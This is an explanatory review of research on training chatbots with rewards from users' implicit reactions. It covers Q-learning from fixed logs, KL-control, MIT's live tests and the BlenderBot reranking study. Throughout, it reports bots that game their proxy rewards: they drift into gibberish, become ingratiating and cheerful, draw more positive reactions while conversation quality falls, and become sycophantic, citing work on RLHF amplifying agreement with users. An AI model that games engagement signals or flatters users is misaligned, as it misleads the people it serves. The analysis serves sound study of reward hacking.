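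The method was tested on three datasets of replies that already had quality or safety labels. The measure was R², the share of the variation in those labels that a reward model explains. Treating silence as dislike gave an R² of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55 on the three datasets, and the correction raised these to 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79. The best existing methods already achieved most of that improvement, reaching 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75. In a further test, a model trained with the corrected rewards responded safely to 93 percent of the harmful requests in a test set, compared with 84 percent for one trained with the uncorrected rewards.

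However, the researchers simulated the reactions in these tests, and as they describe it, the chance of a reaction depended on whether the reply was good, not on what kind of reply it was. The tests are therefore much better evidence about what happens when users don't react than about differences between kinds of reply, such as jokes and sympathy. The method also assumes that every reaction signals approval. But people laugh at broken bots, and Hong and colleagues point out that users may share a reply because they like it or to complain about it.

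Rewarding the user's sentiment avoids the problem of silence, since every message has a tone, but the topic also affects the score. If the man with the failed bread starts describing his grandmother's funeral, his next message will probably be sad no matter how kind the bot is. A bot that steers him back to baking may get a higher reward.

### When a bot trains on the signal

A signal that tracks quality in a log may stop doing so once a bot trains on it, because training leads the bot to write replies that hardly occur in the log. See and colleagues' experiment with rare words shows how. When someone mentioned studying law, the ordinary bot replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a mild push toward rare words, it also asked how long they had been studying. With the strongest push, it wrote "Oh wow!" followed by a string of fragments in several languages. Ratings of engagingness rose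 at first, then dropped as the replies turned into nonsense. If the researchers had tested only the milder settings, they could have concluded that rarer words always improve a reply, and a bot trained to use them would have written gibberish.

Sentiment and laughter could fail as rewards in a way that is harder to detect. In the MIT log, users' messages tended to be more cheerful after replies they had upvoted. But a bot can also get cheerful thanks by offering pleasantries. If the bots in the log seldom did this, cheerfulness could track votes there and stop tracking them once a bot was trained to produce it. To check, developers have to train a bot on the signal and then ask people to judge its conversations by some other measure.

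## Learning from a fixed chat log while staying close to normal language

Off-policy learning means training a policy on data that a different policy produced. Jaques and colleagues named their method Way Off-Policy because their log came from more than 40 earlier chatbots, which differed widely in design and in the language they had learned. By 2020 the log had grown to 46,061 pairs of user message and bot reply. The team kept 45,179 after removing profanity, one-character messages and invalid input.

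### One word at a time

The method treats a reply as a series of choices. The state *s* is all the text of the conversation so far, including any part of the reply the bot has already written. The action *a* is the next word, which the bot picks from a vocabulary of 20,000. The user's answer to the completed reply supplies the reward *r* and becomes part of the state for the bot's next reply.

The underlying algorithm, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for every possible next word. This is the total discounted reward the bot can expect if it picks that word now and the best available words afterward. A neural network produces the estimates, and for each word in the log, training moves the estimate toward a target:

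$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_T(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the state after the word, and the maximum is the highest of the 20,000 estimates for the next word. Q_T is a second copy of the network that changes more slowly, which keeps the targets more stable during training. In the middle of a reply, the user hasn't reacted yet, so a word's target depends entirely on the estimated value of the next word. At the last word, *r* is the score for the user's answer, and the next estimate is for the first word of the bot's next reply.

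The reward for a laugh is passed back through the reply one word at a time. If the team's discount factor of 0.5 applies at every word, as the published formula implies, the first word of a ten-word reply receives 1/512 of the reward. The user's reaction would then influence the end of the bot's reply far more than the beginning.

### Why untested words look so good

Suppose the bot has written "your bread sounds" and every possible next word is really worth 1 point. The log contains many similar replies with "great", so the network's estimate for that word is accurate, at 1.0. The log has no replies with "purple", "seventeen", "Tuesday" or "of" in this position, and the network's estimates for them are 0.2, 1.9, 0.6 and 1.3. These four estimates are right on average, but the algorithm uses the highest one, 1.9, to value the preceding word. It therefore overrates "sounds" as well as "seventeen".

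The problem gets worse as the vocabulary grows. A typical game used to test these algorithms has roughly eight possible moves. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of eight estimates would be about 1.4 standard deviations too high on average. With 20,000 words, the highest would be about 4 standard deviations too high.

The error also accumulates, because each target includes the next estimate, but the low discount factor limits how much. If taking the maximum adds an error of 0.9 at every step, the error carried over from later estimates levels off at 0.9 when γ is 0.5 and at about 89 when γ is 0.99.

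This optimism is useful in online training. The bot would tell someone that their bread sounds seventeen, the person would react with confusion, and the estimate would fall. With a fixed log, nobody reacts to the sentence, so the estimate stays high and training steers the bot toward saying it. Researchers call this extrapolation error. The MIT team's plain version of Q-learning, Batch Q, produced the gibberish described earlier and moved further from normal language as training went on.

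### Pessimism about the unknown

The first remedy is to start both copies of the network from a language model already trained on ordinary conversations, such as those on Reddit. This makes the initial estimates less noisy and gives "seventeen" a low starting score. But Batch Q also started this way, so this remedy alone is not enough. Later updates can overwrite what the language model learned.

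The second remedy uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. The team ran the slower network M = 5 times for each estimate, with different units switched off each time, and used the lowest result. For "great", the five results might be 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, which gives a value of 0.9. For "seventeen", they might be 1.9, 0.4, 2.3, −0.2 and 1.6, which gives −0.2. "Seventeen" has the higher average but gets the lower value because its estimates vary much more.

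An older method takes the lower of the estimates from two separate networks. It needs more memory and computing power, and two networks that start from the same language model would hardly be independent.

Dropout has a similar weakness because the five runs use mostly the same weights and can share the same mistake. Even if their errors were independent, the highest of 20,000 such minimums would still be slightly more than one standard deviation too high. In the live tests, people gave Batch Q poor ratings with or without this remedy.

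### A price for unusual words

The third remedy, KL-control, made the biggest difference. The team kept an unchanged copy of the pretrained language model, known as the prior, and used it as the standard of normal language. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the bot's distribution over texts, q, has moved from the prior's distribution, p:

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

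It is zero if the two are identical, and it becomes large if the bot often writes things that are almost impossible under the prior. Training then maximizes the average reward minus this divergence:

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}{c} - D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

A larger value of the constant c makes the reward count for less relative to staying close to normal language. The team used c = 2.

To train the bot word by word, the researchers had to split this objective into a score for each word. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm is a sum. If π(a|s) is the probability that the bot picks word a in state s, the objective becomes

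$$L = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{r_t}{c} - \log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{p(a_t|s_t)}\right]$$

Subtracting the logarithm of this ratio is the same as adding log p and subtracting log π. The log p term penalizes unusual words. A word with a prior probability of 0.1 subtracts 2.3 points, and one with a probability of 0.00001 subtracts 11.5. The −log π term rewards unpredictability, which discourages the bot from settling on a few stock lines. If the bot writes exactly like the prior, the two terms cancel out for every word.

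### Replacing the maximum

The team also used Ψ-learning, a "soft" version of Q-learning. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) had adapted it in *Sequence Tutor* to train a melody generator to follow rules of music theory without losing what it had learned from real tunes.

Let Ψ(s, a) be the value of a word, counting its reward, its fine and everything that comes later, but not its own bonus for unpredictability. The value of a state is then the average over the bot's possible choices:

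$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[\Psi(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

The policy that maximizes this value gives each word a probability proportional to e^Ψ:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\Psi(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\Psi(s,b)}}$$

With these probabilities, the expression in square brackets comes to the same number for every word, namely the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. That number is therefore the value of the state, and it replaces the maximum in the update:

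$$\Psi(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{r}{c} + \log p(a|s) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}$$

Jaques and colleagues argue that this reduces overestimation because it avoids a hard maximum over noisy estimates. That can't be the whole explanation, since the logarithm of the sum is never smaller than the highest Ψ in it. Much of the protection comes from the prior, which is part of every Ψ. If G is the rest of a word's value, so that Ψ = log p + G, the value of the next state is

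$$\log \sum_{a'} p(a'|s')\,e^{G(s',a')}$$

This soft average gives normal words the most weight. Suppose that ordinary words share 99.99 percent of the prior's probability and each have a G of 1, while an untested word has the remaining 0.01 percent and a G of 5, which is far too high. The maximum G would be 5, but the soft average is 1.005.

KL-control penalizes distance from normal language, not from the log, so the chatbot can still favor replies that the log doesn't cover. For example, a phrase can be common on Reddit but absent from the 45,000 logged replies. Its estimated value is then a guess, and the penalty does little to discourage the chatbot from using it. The researchers expected some protection because words that are likely under the prior are also likely to appear in the log. In 2019 the team also tried a prior that averaged several of the models behind the log, which should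 bring the prior closer to the log.

### Filtering words instead of penalizing them

For comparison, the researchers adapted an existing method that uses the prior only as a filter. Their version, discrete batch-constrained Q-learning (DBCQ), draws several candidate words from the prior and picks the one with the highest Q-value. This should help avoid gibberish, because the prior is a model of normal language.

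However, DBCQ does not constrain the Q-values themselves to stay close to the prior. As training goes on, the Q-network drifts away from normal language, as it does in Batch Q, and its estimates for ordinary words become unrealistic. DBCQ uses these estimates to choose among the candidates. According to Jaques and colleagues, the resulting replies were highly varied because they were close to random.

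A filter can let odd words through. Suppose, for example, that odd words hold 1 percent of the prior's probability at each position, and that the Q-network wrongly rates all of them above ordinary words. If a bot samples from the prior, about 14 percent of its 15-word replies will contain an odd word. If it instead draws ten candidates for each position and picks the one with the highest Q-value, it will choose an odd word whenever one is drawn, and about 78 percent of its replies will contain one.

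### Which replies the penalty lets through

The objective has a simple solution at the level of whole replies, ignoring the discount. The best distribution multiplies each reply's prior probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/c}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in a few lines, consists of rewriting the objective as

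$$L(q) = \log Z - D_{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) compares this optimization to updating a belief, with the language model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a bot has only three possible replies to a message. One is an ordinary remark with no reward, one is a pleasantry with a reward of 3, and one is a nonsense question that exploits the reward and earns 6. With c = 2, the formula gives these results:

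| Reply | Prior probability | Reward | Prior × e^(r/2) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remark | 60% | 0 | 0.6000 | 25.1% |
| Pleasantry | 39.999% | 3 | 1.7926 | 74.9% |
| Nonsense question | 0.001% | 6 | 0.0002 | 0.008% |

Without the penalty, the best policy is to ask the nonsense question every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because the bot would still give only the best reply. With the penalty, always asking the nonsense question scores 3 − 11.5 = −8.5, leaving the prior unchanged scores 0.6, and the mixture in the table scores 0.87.

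The penalty therefore prevents gibberish but not ingratiation, because pleasantries are already normal language. This is an inference from the formula, and the numbers are invented. Real training uses a discount and a small chat log, and stops short of an exact optimum. But the inference fits the overly sweet tone of the MIT bots.

Changing c doesn't help much. At c = 10, the pleasantry still rises from 40 to 47 percent. At c = 0.5, it reaches almost 99 percent, and the nonsense question reaches 1 percent. At c = 0.2, the nonsense question reaches 99 percent. The ordinary remark never rises above its original 60 percent because it has the lowest reward.

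The protection against nonsense also depends on the size of the rewards. At c = 2, the nonsense question would need a reward of about 24 to become as likely as the pleasantry. The 2019 reward for words elicited had a weight of 0.148 and no upper limit, so a confusing question could reach that level by prompting a reply of about 164 words.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same formula to compare two outputs. Their relative odds are

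$$\frac{q^*(x_1)}{q^*(x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}\,e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/c}$$

When two replies are equally likely under the prior, only the reward separates them. Suppose "your loaf sounds delicious" and "your oven may be too cool" are equally normal replies to the man with the failed bread. If the compliment earns 2 points more, the bot will choose it 2.7 times as often at c = 2, even if the remark about the oven would have saved his next loaf.

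### How common habits grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much a habit grows under this kind of training. If a share P of the prior's replies have the habit, the share changes by

$$\frac{P(1-P)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/c) among replies with the habit and m₀ is the average among replies without it. The factor P(1 − P) is tiny for habits that are very rare or nearly universal. With the rewards from the table, a pleasantry that starts at 40 percent gains 35 percentage points, while one that starts at 1 percent gains only about 3.

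Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with the user. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score and less common on the others.

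These reward models learned from people's comparisons of replies, so the percentages may not apply to rewards based on laughter or sentiment. The formula applies whatever the source of the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. A developer could penalize empty pleasantries the same way, but would need a reliable way to detect them.

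### From chat logs to human preferences

Researchers soon applied the KL penalty beyond chat logs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) credit Jaques and colleagues for the idea. They asked people to choose the best of four texts, trained a reward model on the choices, and trained the language model GPT-2 to raise the reward model's score minus a penalty. The penalty was the logarithm of the ratio of π to p above, taken over whole replies and multiplied by a constant that serves the same purpose as c.

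The penalty had a somewhat different purpose here. The reward model was reliable only for text similar to what it had learned from, and the penalty kept GPT-2 close to such text. Gaps in a fixed log weren't a concern, because GPT-2 generated new text throughout training. When people judged only the style of a passage, the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. This recipe became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the KL penalty became a standard part of it. Meta's researchers also used a KL term when they trained on hearts.

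### What the penalty can't fix

A KL penalty limits how far training can move a bot from its original language model, but it can't correct errors in the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same distance from the original model, training with the penalty yields more proxy reward than training without one, but no more true reward. Developers could often do about as well by stopping training early.

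*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the penalty leads to near-optimal behavior only if the prior or the proxy reward is already good enough. If the prior is dull, a strong penalty will keep the bot dull, and weakening the penalty will make its behavior depend mostly on the reward, including any flaws in it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that weakening the penalty for straying from the prior can keep improving true quality if the reward's errors are unrelated to true quality and very large errors are extremely rare (light-tailed). If huge errors are more common (heavy-tailed), a bot can earn an enormous reward while staying close to the prior, without being any better than the prior.

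Suppose one reply in a million earns 10,000 points by mistake. A bot that gives such a reply once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10, yet its KL divergence from the prior is only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality. A raw word count is a riskier reward, because one user can paste in a whole article. Capping the count would remove this particular risk by bounding the reward.

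The formula for the optimum doesn't fully predict the result of training, either, because the route that training takes evidently matters. Some developers periodically replace the prior with the current version of the model. In theory, doing this several times should have the same effect as using a weaker penalty from the start. In experiments from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), it produced roughly the expected proxy reward but a significantly higher true reward than keeping a single prior.

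In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty by calculating the optimum exactly. They gave a language model 58 trivia questions in which the user had stated a wrong belief, and allowed it only two answers, the correct one and the user's. The model initially chose the wrong answer 3.1 percent of the time. Applying the formula with a reward for agreeing with the user, at a setting equivalent to c = 0.25, raised the error rate to 37.7 percent. A fairly rare habit can therefore grow a lot if the reward is weighted heavily enough.

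They also tried to repair the reward by replacing its score with the truth for a limited number of answers. When they drew 256 answers from the model's normal output, the error rate stayed above 33 percent, because about 97 percent of the answers they checked were already correct. The error rate fell to 2.1 percent when they drew 256 answers from a mix in which about half were wrong.

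## Live tests of bots trained on sentiment, laughter and length

Jaques and colleagues at MIT twice paid strangers to chat with bots trained on people's reactions. In 2019, they collected 718 ratings from 90 people. In 2020, they trained new bots on the larger log and collected 600 ratings from 80 people.

The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and chatted with about eight bots each. They could write about anything, but each chat had to last at least three turns in 2019 and six in 2020. Then they rated the bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness (whether its replies fit what they had written) and empathy. The five ratings add up to a total between 5 and 35.

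The average ratings in the appendix of the 2020 paper are the ones from 2019, so there were two experiments, not three. The appendix describes the 2019 tests, which used a different language model, as further tests that replicate the main findings. It also includes an important score that the 2019 paper left out.

### The original model beat the trained bots

The missing score was for the prior, the original language model. In 2019, the researchers acknowledged in a footnote that their bots had not beaten the prior on quality, but they did not print its ratings. The table compares it with bots trained on the full mix of rewards.

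| Bot | 2019 total | 2020 total | 2020 votes | 2020 reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 18.59 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL-control with Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| DBCQ | 10.58 | 10.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Batch Q with dropout remedy | 11.07 | 9.38 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Batch Q | 10.92 | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

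The last two columns are in standard deviations from the average. "Votes" combines the upvotes and downvotes that people gave to individual replies, and "reactions" is a score for how positively they responded in their own messages. The printed 2019 total for Batch Q is 11.91, but its five ratings add up to 10.92.

The researchers emphasized that the two KL-control bots did significantly better than DBCQ and both versions of Batch Q. This is good evidence that a penalty for straying from normal language helps when a bot learns from a fixed log. But the comparison leaves out the original model, which had the highest ratings. In 2020, its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 14.1 to 18.0, compared with 10.6 to 13.8 for the better KL-control bot. The intervals did not overlap in 2019 either.

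The KL-control bots nevertheless did what the researchers had trained them to do. In 2020, the Ψ-learning version drew the most positive reactions of the six bots, but people gave it fewer upvotes and much lower ratings than the original model, so conversation quality fell even as the proxy for it rose. The 2019 results point the same way, but the difference in reactions was much smaller (0.03 against −0.05), and the researchers gave no margins of error for these scores.

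The rating for diversity fell the most. In 2020, it fell from 4.05 for the original model to 2.30 for the Ψ-learning bot, which accounts for more than a third of the drop in the total, and the rating for empathy fell from 3.08 to 2.40. In 2019, the rating for diversity fell from 4.66 to 2.82, but the rating for empathy hardly changed (3.45 and 3.47).

### Nonsense and relentless cheer

The Batch Q bot kept asking questions until each reply reached its limit of 30 words and punctuation marks. Its answer to "hey, what's up?" included "how do you work for you... you want to talk to me?" In 2020, people rated its diversity 1.15, close to the lowest possible score.

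They rated its fluency 2.85, about the same as the 2.88 for the better KL-control bot, even though the penalty was meant to keep the language normal. The penalty had a clearer effect in 2019, when Batch Q scored 2.36 for fluency and the KL-control bots scored 3.24 and 3.73. The effect of the dropout remedy is also hard to judge. The 2020 paper says it modestly improved fluency, but the rating in that paper's experiment fell from 2.85 to 2.15. The claim does fit the 2019 results, in which fluency rose from 2.36 to 2.46.

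The KL-control bots had a narrow emotional range. A typical line was "so, i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people." About three and a half years after the first experiment, Jaques joked on the podcast Talk RL that the bot was "the most Canadian dialogue agent you could train," and described it as overly positive, polite and cheerful.

The researchers noticed this drift after training. To measure it, they wrote lists of phrases and checked how often a bot's replies contained one. The polite list included "no worries" and "have a great day", the supportive list included "you'll be fine" and "keep your head up", and the cheerful list included "happy", "excited" and "looking forward". In 2020 they added compliments, such as "you're the best".

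Because the researchers wrote the lists after reading the bots' replies, the counts are better for comparing bots than for discovering how training changed them. If the bots had also become vaguer or more evasive, the lists would not have shown it. Matching phrases also ignores context, so "I'm not happy at all" would count as cheerful. "You'll be fine" may comfort someone nervous about an interview but sound dismissive to someone who has just lost a job.

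At least one of the listed supportive phrases, "I'm in the same boat", can appear without reward training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues show a similar bot, trained on Reddit conversations without any reinforcement learning, writing "i am in the same boat" while chatting with itself. This fits the idea that reward training with a KL penalty amplifies pleasantries the prior already produces, though one example can't establish it.

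The bot rewarded only for laughter became the most supportive and cheerful of the bots trained on a single reward, rather than the joke-teller one might expect. The researchers called this interesting but did not explain it. One possible reason is that the log contained little laughter, and a small language model had little chance of learning what makes a joke funny. People also type "haha" in friendly exchanges where nobody has joked, and friendliness is easier to imitate than humor.

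The ratings suggest that people tired of the laughter bot. In 2019, it got the second-highest empathy rating of the eight single-reward bots (3.20), but the lowest diversity rating (2.33) and the worst score on votes.

The bot rewarded for eliciting more words did not get people to write the most. Some replies in a conversation log precede long messages, but message length also depends on the person and the topic, so a bot that copies those replies may not get the same response from someone new.

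In the 2020 experiment, repetition increased both within replies and across chats, even though the two repetition rewards made up 30 percent of the total weight. The bots could see only the last five utterances, so by the end of a chat with six turns on each side, a bot could not deliberately avoid repeating its opening lines. This may be part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why training increased repetition, because the original model had the same limit and repeated itself less.

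### One reward at a time

The researchers also trained bots on single rewards, all using the same KL-control method. The table compares their total ratings with the original language model's. The margins of error are about 1.4 to 2.3 points, so most differences between neighboring scores mean little.

| Reward | 2019 total | 2020 total |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Question | 14.71 | 14.05 |
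| Words elicited | 13.70 | – |
| Sentiment transition | 13.60 | – |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | – |
| Votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Shared words | – | 14.60 |
| Avoiding repetition | – | 15.48 |
| Bot sentiment | – | 12.05 |
| Original language model | 18.59 | 16.03 |

The bot rewarded for user sentiment did best in 2019, and the one rewarded for avoiding repetition, a reward that does not depend on people's reactions, did best in 2020. Neither bot scored higher than the original model, though the difference in 2020 was well within the margin of error. The 2020 comparison is also indirect, because different people probably judged the single-reward bots and the original model. The 600 ratings are what two groups of 40 would produce if one group rated seven bots and the other eight.

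The bots rewarded for their own positive sentiment and for similarity in meaning scored lowest in 2020, even though both rewards had passed the team's test against the votes in the log. A signal can therefore track logged votes and still produce one of the worst bots when used as a reward.

The bot rewarded for its own positive sentiment sounded more positive than the original model. People's messages to it became more positive too, though they may simply have been returning its good wishes. Among the eight single-reward bots of 2020, it had the best score for reactions (0.14) but the lowest rating for quality (1.90 out of 7) and the lowest total.

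The bot trained on conversation length had a middling score of 13.57. This doesn't show that rewarding long chats is harmless, because training may hardly have affected how long people stayed. Jaques recalled on Talk RL that rewards discounted across a whole conversation were very difficult to optimize. She also remembered that the team spread the reward for a single reply evenly over its words. If she remembered correctly, the beginning of a reply got more credit for a laugh than the published formula implies.

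The results are inconsistent on whether mixing rewards helps. In 2019, the Ψ-learning bot trained on a mix of all eight rewards scored 14.67, higher than six of the eight single-reward bots. In 2020, the equivalent bot scored 11.30, lower than all eight single-reward bots. The change of judges may explain some of this difference.

### Did reactions work better than votes?

Jaques and colleagues concluded in 2020 that implicit signals outperformed votes as a reward, but their main evidence does not support this. The bot rewarded for user sentiment got the highest quality rating, 2.60, and the bot rewarded for votes got 2.53. That difference of 0.07 is much smaller than the margins of error, which were 0.49 and 0.51.

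The order is reversed on the total rating, where the vote-trained bot got 14.53, slightly more than the bots trained on user sentiment (14.40) and laughter (14.28). Only the bots rewarded for shared words and for avoiding repetition scored higher, and a program can calculate both rewards from the chat without knowing whether the user liked the reply.

The 2019 results support the claim better. The bot trained on user sentiment scored 15.40, compared with 13.00 for the one trained on votes. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but chance is a less convincing explanation for a gap of that size. The bot trained on laughter did no better than the one trained on votes, so at most the evidence favors one reaction over votes in one of the two experiments.

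The researchers sensibly suggested that votes might make a poor reward because people rarely cast them. In 2020 the vote-trained bot also failed to attract more upvotes than the others. In the podcast interview, Jaques repeated that imperfect signals such as sentiment had worked better than votes. The experiments support the claim that votes are scarce more strongly than the claim that these other signals work better.

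Votes may still be useful for checking a bot trained on something else. Each year's experiment had one set of bots comparing training methods and another comparing rewards, for four sets in total. In every set, the correlation between a bot's votes and its total rating, calculated from the published averages, is between 0.70 and 0.96, while the correlation between reactions and total rating varies from about −0.5 to 0.8.

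Each correlation covers only six or eight bots, and the same people supplied the votes and the ratings, so some agreement between the two is unsurprising. The reactions came from those people too, but agreed with their ratings much less consistently. A developer who trains on sentiment could therefore track votes as well, and stop if sentiment rises while votes fall. This check would have flagged the KL-control bots in 2020.

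### Why training made conversations worse

In 2020, the researchers gave two main explanations, one of which was the small size of the log. They suspected that this had also caused the repetition. Jaques later suggested, similarly, that the bot had quickly overfitted, learning the peculiarities of a small dataset instead of patterns that hold more widely.

The other explanation was that the rewards left out much of what makes a conversation good. The team proposed looking for rewards that cover many turns. It had already called its rewards an imperfect proxy in 2019.

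More chats should help if the log was too small, but they could make matters worse if the rewards were wrong, because the bot would learn to earn those rewards more effectively. The 2020 log was about three times as large as the 2019 one, yet the gap between the original model and the best bot trained on the full mix was almost the same, 3.85 points compared with 3.92. The team also changed the rewards and the language model, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of more data, but it gives no sign that tripling the data helped.

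Jaques and colleagues also argued that a lower rating can be acceptable, because a company may need its bot to be polite and positive even if some users enjoy the conversation less. This is a reasonable defense of using the method to control a bot's tone, but not of using reactions to measure how good a conversation is, because a developer who wants politeness can reward it directly.

The bots were also very weak by current standards. The main 2020 model was a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, and had 76.6 million parameters (the numbers set during training). Reward training took about 30 minutes per bot on one graphics card. A bot rated a middling 4 on every scale would total 20, and even the original model scored below that in both years. A more capable model might learn better ways to please people than repeating that it is excited, and more effective ways to flatter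 them.

In 2020, the researchers tried three stopping points for each trained bot and three sets of reward weights, and chose among them based on their own chats with the bots. This extra selection favored the trained bots, which makes the original model's lead over them more convincing. But the differences among the trained bots may partly reflect the researchers' taste.

The participants were online task workers in the United States who were paid to chat briefly with a series of bots. Their ratings show how the bots came across in a first conversation. Users of a companion app may talk to the same bot for months, and over that time they could tire of constant reassurance or come to rely on it.

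### Rewarding whole replies

Saleh and colleagues, including several of the MIT researchers, tried to fix the training method instead of the log. Their bot trained by chatting with a fixed copy of itself. Each chat started with a random sentence from the training data and ended after seven utterances, because longer chats tended to wander off topic. The bot could try new replies and have them scored immediately, so it didn't have to estimate the value of words missing from a log.

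This approach doesn't use real human reactions, however. The five rewards scored the text of the simulated chats for positive sentiment, questions, similarity, avoiding repetition and avoiding toxic language, with half the weight on avoiding repetition. The results are therefore evidence about similar rewards used with a different learning method, but not about learning from people.

The bot writes a reply in two steps. It first picks a list of numbers, z, that represents the reply as a whole, and then picks the words one at a time. Earlier methods adjusted only the choice of words. The new method adjusts both choices by minimizing

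$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\alpha R \ln p(z|s) + \beta R \ln \pi(a|z,s)\right]$$

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the sequence of words in the reply, and R is the discounted reward that follows. The constants α and β set how strongly the reward affects each step. Minimizing this quantity makes both the overall plan and the exact words more probable if R is positive and less probable if R is negative.

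If the bot earns a high reward for "what do you do for fun?", adjusting the words makes that sentence more likely, while adjusting z can make the bot more likely to ask questions in varying wording. This may be why the word-by-word version of the question bot kept asking a single question, while the two-level version asked different ones.

The two methods were equally good at teaching the bot to sound positive and avoid toxic language. The researchers suggest that these goals depend mostly on individual word choices. The two-level method was better at teaching the bot to avoid repetition and stay close to the user's message, which require it to consider the reply as a whole.

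The team recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for two comparisons. The workers rated quality, fluency, diversity and relatedness, for a total score between 4 and 28. The two-level bot trained on all five rewards scored 14.49, the word-by-word bot trained on the same rewards scored 13.84, and the original language model scored 14.27. The researchers present the two-level bot's score as an improvement over the original model, but they give no margins of error, and a lead of 0.22 points could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that the two-level method changed the bot's behavior without an obvious loss of quality, which neither MIT experiment achieved with its mix of rewards.

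The same comparison included a bot trained on the MIT chat log with Ψ-learning, which got the lowest total of the six bots, 11.17. This is a third group of ratings in which training on logged reactions did badly against an ordinary language model, although the research teams overlapped.

The comparison of single rewards is harder to interpret because the printed totals don't match the ratings beside them. The four ratings for the two-level question bot add up to 15.48, not 14.14, and those for its word-by-word counterpart add up to 11.23, not 9.80. The other totals are also between 1.2 and 1.6 points too low. Correcting the totals leaves these two bots in first and last place, but it puts the two-level question bot more than a point ahead of the original model's score in the other comparison, instead of slightly behind it.

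Saleh and colleagues interpreted longer chats as a sign of engagement, since people could stop after three turns. The two-level bot trained on all five rewards had the longest chats in its group, with an average length of 12.84, compared with 10.94 for the original model. But the original model had the second-highest ratings of the six bots despite having the shortest chats. Across the ten single-reward bots, chat length and the printed total have a correlation of about −0.6, but it is close to zero without the bot that kept repeating its question.

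The bots tried to ingratiate themselves with users here too, even though no user's reaction had rewarded this. When a user mentioned reading and cycling to the two-level bot trained on positive sentiment, it replied, "i'm so excited for you!" When the user thanked it, it answered, "you're a good person". The bot trained to avoid toxic language swore less, but when a user wrote "you're so stupid", it replied, "you're cute".

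## Choosing replies by predicted reaction: the BlenderBot study

The MIT team and Saleh and colleagues used rewards to change the language model. Developers can also leave the model unchanged, have it write several replies to each message, and send the one that a second model predicts will draw the best reaction. Researchers call this reranking, and the companion app Chai has used it on its customers. Pang and colleagues used it to compare six implicit signals on Meta's BlenderBot, in a study they released in 2023 and published in 2024. BlenderBot is long outdated, but this is still the clearest comparison of what happens when a developer swaps one signal for another.

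The data came from public use of BlenderBot between August 2022 and January 2023. Meta released the data along with *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). The log holds 3.1 million bot messages and as many user messages, about 67 times as many as the 2020 MIT log.

### From reactions to a choice among 20 replies

The researchers labeled each bot message good or bad according to what the user did next. They used four kinds of label:

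- **Replied:** the user sent another message.
- **Length:** the user's next message had at least k words, with k set to 5 or 20.
- **Sentiment:** the next message had at least five words and a positive tone. A looser version also accepted a neutral tone.
- **Joy:** the next message had at least five words, and an emotion classifier labeled it as joyful.

The sentiment and joy labels require at least five words because the classifiers struggled with very short messages and the team took such messages as a sign that the user didn't want to engage.

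In one example, the bot asks what is special about an orchestra's conductor, and the user replies with 23 enthusiastic words. In another, the bot describes its favorite noodles and asks what the user likes, and the user replies "Okk pizza". The first reply earns the bot's message a good label on every signal, while the second earns one only on "replied". That signal is very lenient because it labels a message bad only if the user left after it.

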